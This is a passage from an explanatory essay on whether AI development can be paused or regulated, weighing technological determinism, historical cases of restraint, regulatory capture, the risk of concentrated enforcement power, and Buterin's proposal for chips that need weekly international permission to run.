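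Mechanize accepts that countries have restricted nuclear power, but says they did so only because coal and gas do the same job. It thinks nuclear weapons are the real test, because they have no substitute, and many countries built them. AI that can do any job would have no substitute either, so a country that refused it would fall behind. On this view, building tools that assist workers instead of replacing them makes no sense, because someone else will build AI that replaces them.

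Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, so the same opportunity doesn't always lead to the same technology. Drago also finds it odd that a company recruits people to bring about something it considers inevitable. A company could consistently do both if it wanted to be first, but the recruiting does suggest that talented people can change the timing. Drago wants these people to build AI that makes workers more valuable, and to do so soon, while ordinary people still have money to spend on it.

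The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account of the determinists' case in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that military and economic competition can make technology look as though it follows its own path. Every society makes choices, but those that turn down a large advantage tend to be conquered, to lose their markets or to copy their rivals. The influence of engineers, politicians and accidents is visible over a few years, but after centuries mostly the winners are left, which makes their technologies look inevitable.

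On this account, the freedom to choose depends on how strong the competition is. Japan had many guns in the 16th century but hardly improved them for about two hundred years after the Tokugawa shoguns ended its civil wars and shut out most foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. The Aztecs also managed without carts for a long time, until they met people with very different technology.

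People often cite human reproductive cloning as an example of restraint. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning is probably biologically possible, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. But a country that bans cloning gives up almost nothing. Most attempts fail, a clone takes twenty years to grow into an ordinary adult, and couples who want children have other options. Dafoe's theory would predict restraint here, so the case can't show that restraint would work for AI.

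Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the result is less bleak than Mechanize suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Many countries that could have built a bomb decided not to, often because they had a powerful ally, a treaty or both. However, no agreement stopped the first countries from building nuclear weapons, and these weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track.

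Biologists have also paused valuable research. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and most laboratories complied. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and the work resumed. This temporary halt resembles the pacing proposals much more than a permanent ban does. But the scientists were a fairly small group, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet.

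Mechanize accepts that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and denies only that humanity could forgo one entirely. Amodei, Altman and Brockman are asking for delay and regulation. So even if Mechanize is right about where technology ends up, its argument is compatible with most of what they propose, though it is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban on AI.

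### Is steering worse than leaving things alone?

Steering might be possible and still be a bad idea. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains why central planners do badly. The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is detail that no ministry could collect, such as which machine is idle this week. Prices put that knowledge to use. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know why. Anyone planning which AI systems a country should have would lack most of the relevant facts.

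Hayek's argument is strong against a ministry that picks inventions, and it gives reason to doubt that Korinek and Stiglitz's planner could exist. It is weaker against general rules. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government can ban poisonous substances or require precautions with them without destroying competition. Regulators took the lead out of petrol without having to design a better engine. A tax can also leave the details to people who know them. Prices reflect what people want only if those people have money, so Hayek's argument gives less support to leaving technology unsteered once most people have lost their income.

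Regulators may also end up serving the companies they regulate. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual result, because companies care far more about their industry's rules than individual members of the public do. Between 1938 and 1978 America's Civil Aeronautics Board didn't let a single new company join the major airlines. AI companies are richer than those airlines were and know far more about their product than any official does. If they wrote the limits in an agreement and measured their own compliance, the agreement would serve their interests from the start.

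Avoiding regulation doesn't stop companies from controlling the evidence about their products. The makers of leaded petrol did so for decades, when there was very little regulation to capture. Regulatory capture is also easier to prevent when evaluators are paid independently of the companies, publish their findings and compete with other evaluators. And a bad regulator can be easier to remove than a bad technology. The US Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated them.

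The danger of concentrated power is more serious. An authority strong enough to stop every company and country from building something could use that power for other purposes. For example, a police force that monitored every computer to prevent dangerous AI would also be very useful to a dictator. If the authority had no rivals, nobody could correct it, and Bostrom's singleton is the extreme case of this problem.

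Unguided development can also concentrate power if a few companies end up doing most of the world's work. A world government may be the greater danger because, unlike several overpowerful companies, it would have no rivals. That is a good reason to keep agreements narrow and spread the power to enforce them.

In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin suggested making industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies each sign a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip in the world or none, so the bodies could pause AI everywhere but couldn't favour an ally or shut down only an enemy. Any one of them could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign, and a country that relied on AI for its hospitals and army might not be willing to give them that much power.
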